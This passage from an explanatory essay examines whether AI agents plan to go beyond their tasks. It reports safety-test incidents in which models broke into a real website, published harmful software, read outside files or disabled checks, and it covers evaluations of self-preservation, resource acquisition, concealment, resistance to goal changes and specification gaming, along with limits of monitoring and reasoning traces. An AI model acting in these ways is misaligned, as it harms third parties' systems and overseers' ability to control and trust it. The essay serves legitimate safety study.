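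MONA therefore limits an agent to strategies whose steps make sense to the overseer, but some of those strategies could give it great power. An overseer who approved of each new ferry route as good business would train a company towards a monopoly. A company trained on single seasons would also build the deep-water port if the overseer valued each stage highly enough.

The evidence is also limited because both language-model experiments had only two steps, and a third, longer experiment took place in a simple grid. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step and may rule out excellent strategies that people don't understand. They don't recommend MONA for current systems.

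### Access beyond the task

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) described three incidents from Anthropic's security tests. In the first, Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.7 to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. The model couldn't reach the fictional target, found the real site and broke into it. This is closer to replanning than to opportunism, because the model changed course only after its first approach had stopped working.

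In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, apparently believing it was in a simulation. The published outline shows no obstacle and no plan to go beyond the test. The third incident involved an internal research model and again followed a failure to reach the intended target.

These cases don't show how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company runs such evaluations many thousands of times and that they favour persistence and creative ways round obstacles. Even rare behaviour will appear under those conditions. Behaviour that occurs on average once in 10,000 runs has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 30,000.

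For Mythos 5.1, a later model, Anthropic reported unwanted actions, some involving disabled checks, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (single responses). It judged that these actions served the user's task rather than an independent goal, and it found no long-term strategic deception in its monitoring. The rate per task could be much higher. If each response carried an independent risk of 0.01 per cent, a task with 200 responses would carry a risk of about 2 per cent.

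An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 read files outside its test environment, an incident Anthropic rated low-severity. Neither the rate nor this brief account shows whether the model planned the action or was reacting to an obstacle.

Evaluators have also looked for power-seeking in tasks that don't involve attacking anything. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had leading models run a simulated computer system and looked for self-preservation, growing autonomy, acquisition of resources, changes to the environment and concealment beyond what the job required. Another language model judged the results, and Azarm and Wei used human judgements to correct its errors. The corrected rates ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent across models.

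Correcting for a judge's errors matters when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge flags 6 per cent of all runs, and its error rates are such that it flags 4 per cent of harmless runs and 90 per cent of harmful ones. The true rate of harmful runs is then (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or about 2.3 per cent.

Azarm and Wei's method detected power-seeking every time they explicitly told models to seek power, but subtle cases might be harder to catch. They found that the models more often exploited flaws in how a task was specified or resisted changes to their goals. As with Mythos 5.1, the overall rates don't separate planned actions from improvised ones.

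### Can a record reveal a plan?

The log of the Opus 4.7 incident would look much the same whether the model had planned in advance to attack the real website if it couldn't reach the fictional one, or decided to do so only after failing to reach it. In either case, a failed attempt would be followed by a new target. The model's earlier writing might help distinguish the two, but written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what drives a choice.

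The clearest evidence comes from *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which 27 models played 1,404 games of four-in-a-row. Companies release only summaries of some models' reasoning, so the analysis covered the 14 models whose full text was available. The researchers converted 9,696 reasoning traces into trees of the moves considered. The deepest line in a tree averaged 1.78 half-moves, compared with an estimated four to six for people.

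Chen and colleagues then tested two formulas for predicting each model's move from its tree. The first used the positions at the ends of all the lines, and the second scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. The second formula did better for every model they analysed. When only one formula was right, it was the second 1,236 times and the first 512 times. Removing paragraphs from the reasoning also indicated that the shallow parts mattered most.

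A deep line of play in a model's written reasoning is often not the model's plan. The models that wrote more won more, but mainly because they considered more first moves.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model may plan without writing the plan down. When Paglieri and colleagues penalised their trained agent for each token of planning, it wrote fewer and shorter plans but scored about as well. They suggest that the agent had learned to do some of its planning inside the network. In the loan experiment, the summaries never mentioned nationality, and the researchers proved that it affected the decisions only by changing it and seeing the decisions change.

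Examining the internals of language models has so far revealed little long-range planning of this kind. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activations usually give a fair idea of the next two tokens of its reasoning but much less information about later ones, except in tasks with a regular pattern. The test might miss plans stored in another form, and it covers the next words of an argument rather than actions in the world.

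Investigators could learn more from an incident by rerunning it. They could restart the agent just before it went beyond its task, delete any plan from its context and count how often it made the same choice. If the choice became rare, the plan had mattered, but if it stayed just as common, the agent could arrive at the same action from its current situation without a written plan.
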